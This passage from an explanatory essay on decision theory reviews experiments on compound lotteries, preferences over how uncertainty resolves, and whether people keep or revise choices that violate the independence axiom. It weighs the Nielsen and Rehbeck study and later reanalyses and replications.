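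That is evidence that not every violation reflects a preference about the whole spread of possibilities. But focusing people on one case also discourages them from considering the others. If someone cares about the whole spread, the description that seems to correct their mistake may just distract them from what they care about.

Other experiments test reduction without asking for a choice partway through. In 2007, Yoram Halevy had people price bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn held five red balls and five black ones. Another was equally likely to contain only red balls or only black ones. A bet on red has a 50% chance of winning with either urn, yet many people priced the two bets differently. Most of those who priced them equally also gave the same price to a bet on an urn with an unknown mix. People who dislike unknown probabilities may therefore dislike uncertainty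 that has more than one stage, even when they know every probability.

People may also care how many times they hear news about a risk. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) starts from experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolve gradually. Its theory describes people who always prefer to learn the result of a multi-stage lottery all at once, and connects this preference with Allais's choices. Such a person might decline to hear the result of the first stage but happily hear the final result.

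When Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Yeşim Orhun and Collin Raymond offered people news about a prize they could do nothing to affect, people generally wanted to know more rather than less. This is compatible with Wakker's theorem, which predicts only that anyone who violates independence and keeps to separability will turn down free information in some situation. The theorem doesn't predict how often such situations arise, so such a person could easily want almost all the news on offer.

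### Whether people stand by their choices

People can break a rule that they would like to follow. In 1952 Allais asked Savage to choose between gambles, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. After thinking it over, Savage reversed one of them and wrote that he had corrected an error, but Allais did not think the original answers were mistaken.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, about rules for choosing before asking them about lotteries, to find out which axioms most people agree with. Colored circles stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Anyone who accepted a rule let it determine a choice for them. For example, if they accepted independence and chose lottery A over lottery B, the rule would select a mixture containing A over the same mixture with B in place of A. Those who declined the rule would choose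 for themselves.

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83% of the subjects accepted independence as a rule. To check that people weren't accepting any rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered one that always picked the opposite mixture, and only 14% accepted it. Yet 75% of those who accepted independence later broke it at least once in their own choices. They were no more likely to follow it than people who had declined it.

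Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each conflict and let them change their lottery choices, give up the rule, or leave both unchanged. Across all six rules in the experiment, people changed their lottery choices in 47% of conflicts and gave up the rule in 13%, which suggests that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The result was weaker for independence, where people changed their lottery choices in 34% of conflicts, gave up the rule in 16% and left 47% unresolved.

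In a follow-up with 500 people online, when participants' lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Some of them may just have been going along with whatever they had agreed to earlier.

The online subjects also took a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer that turns out to be wrong. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to give up independence (36% versus 17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If careful thought led people to accept independence, the higher scorers should have been the ones who more often changed their choices.

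Other researchers have often drawn a broader conclusion from the headline figures than these details support. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, found that 55 of the 86 papers they examined cite the experiment as evidence that violations are mistakes, or that people will revise them. They reanalysed the data one rule at a time, allowing for each person having made many of the choices. People revised their lotteries to fit the standard rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, and independence was not one of them. The two were transitivity and the rule that a person who picks a lottery from three options should also pick it when one of the others is no longer available.

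That agrees with experiments in which people are given arguments for the rule directly. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against Allais's choices, and most of those who had violated Savage's principle kept doing so. Bayle and colleagues cite a recent replication in which violations also persisted after people were given Savage's arguments.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look better. They ran a similar experiment in Bonn without the opposite rules and analysed the choices of 237 people. They also called each rule a "choice assistant" and let people revise all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule.

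The experiments tested only the part of independence that Allais's choices violate, which closely resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 82% of participants accepted this rule, compared with about 40% in Bonn. The Bonn participants were not rejecting every rule, since 83% accepted the rule against choosing a lottery that offers worse chances at every level of prize.

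Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as deliberate if the person broke a rule, declined it at the end and was still breaking it after a chance to revise. They classed it as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it. Across the four rules they tested, about 70% of the violations that fitted either description were classed as deliberate. However, this would include violations by a person who ignored the rules and never changed anything.

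The two designs therefore bias the results in opposite directions. One presents a sensible rule next to a silly one, and the other makes it easy to keep an earlier choice. In both, many people stand by their violations and others take them back, but the proportions depend too much on the presentation to tell which group is larger.

Even a reliable figure would not settle whether breaking independence is irrational. A quarter of the online subjects accepted the opposite rule, which nobody defends, so a rule is not good just because people accept it. If nearly everyone accepted independence on reflection, that would be some reason to take it seriously, but a person who rejected it could still be right.

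It is also unclear what people are accepting. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented each mixture in the lottery questions as a single list of final probabilities, so someone who accepts independence for lotteries in stages but rejects reduction could break the experiment's rule without being inconsistent. They suggest using the same method to study reduction and dynamic consistency. A version for separability would ask people to choose between a rule that decides for them based only on what can still happen and a rule that carries out the plan they ranked highest at the start. The experiments on staged choice suggest what most people would do after the coin lands tails, but not which of these rules they would pick.
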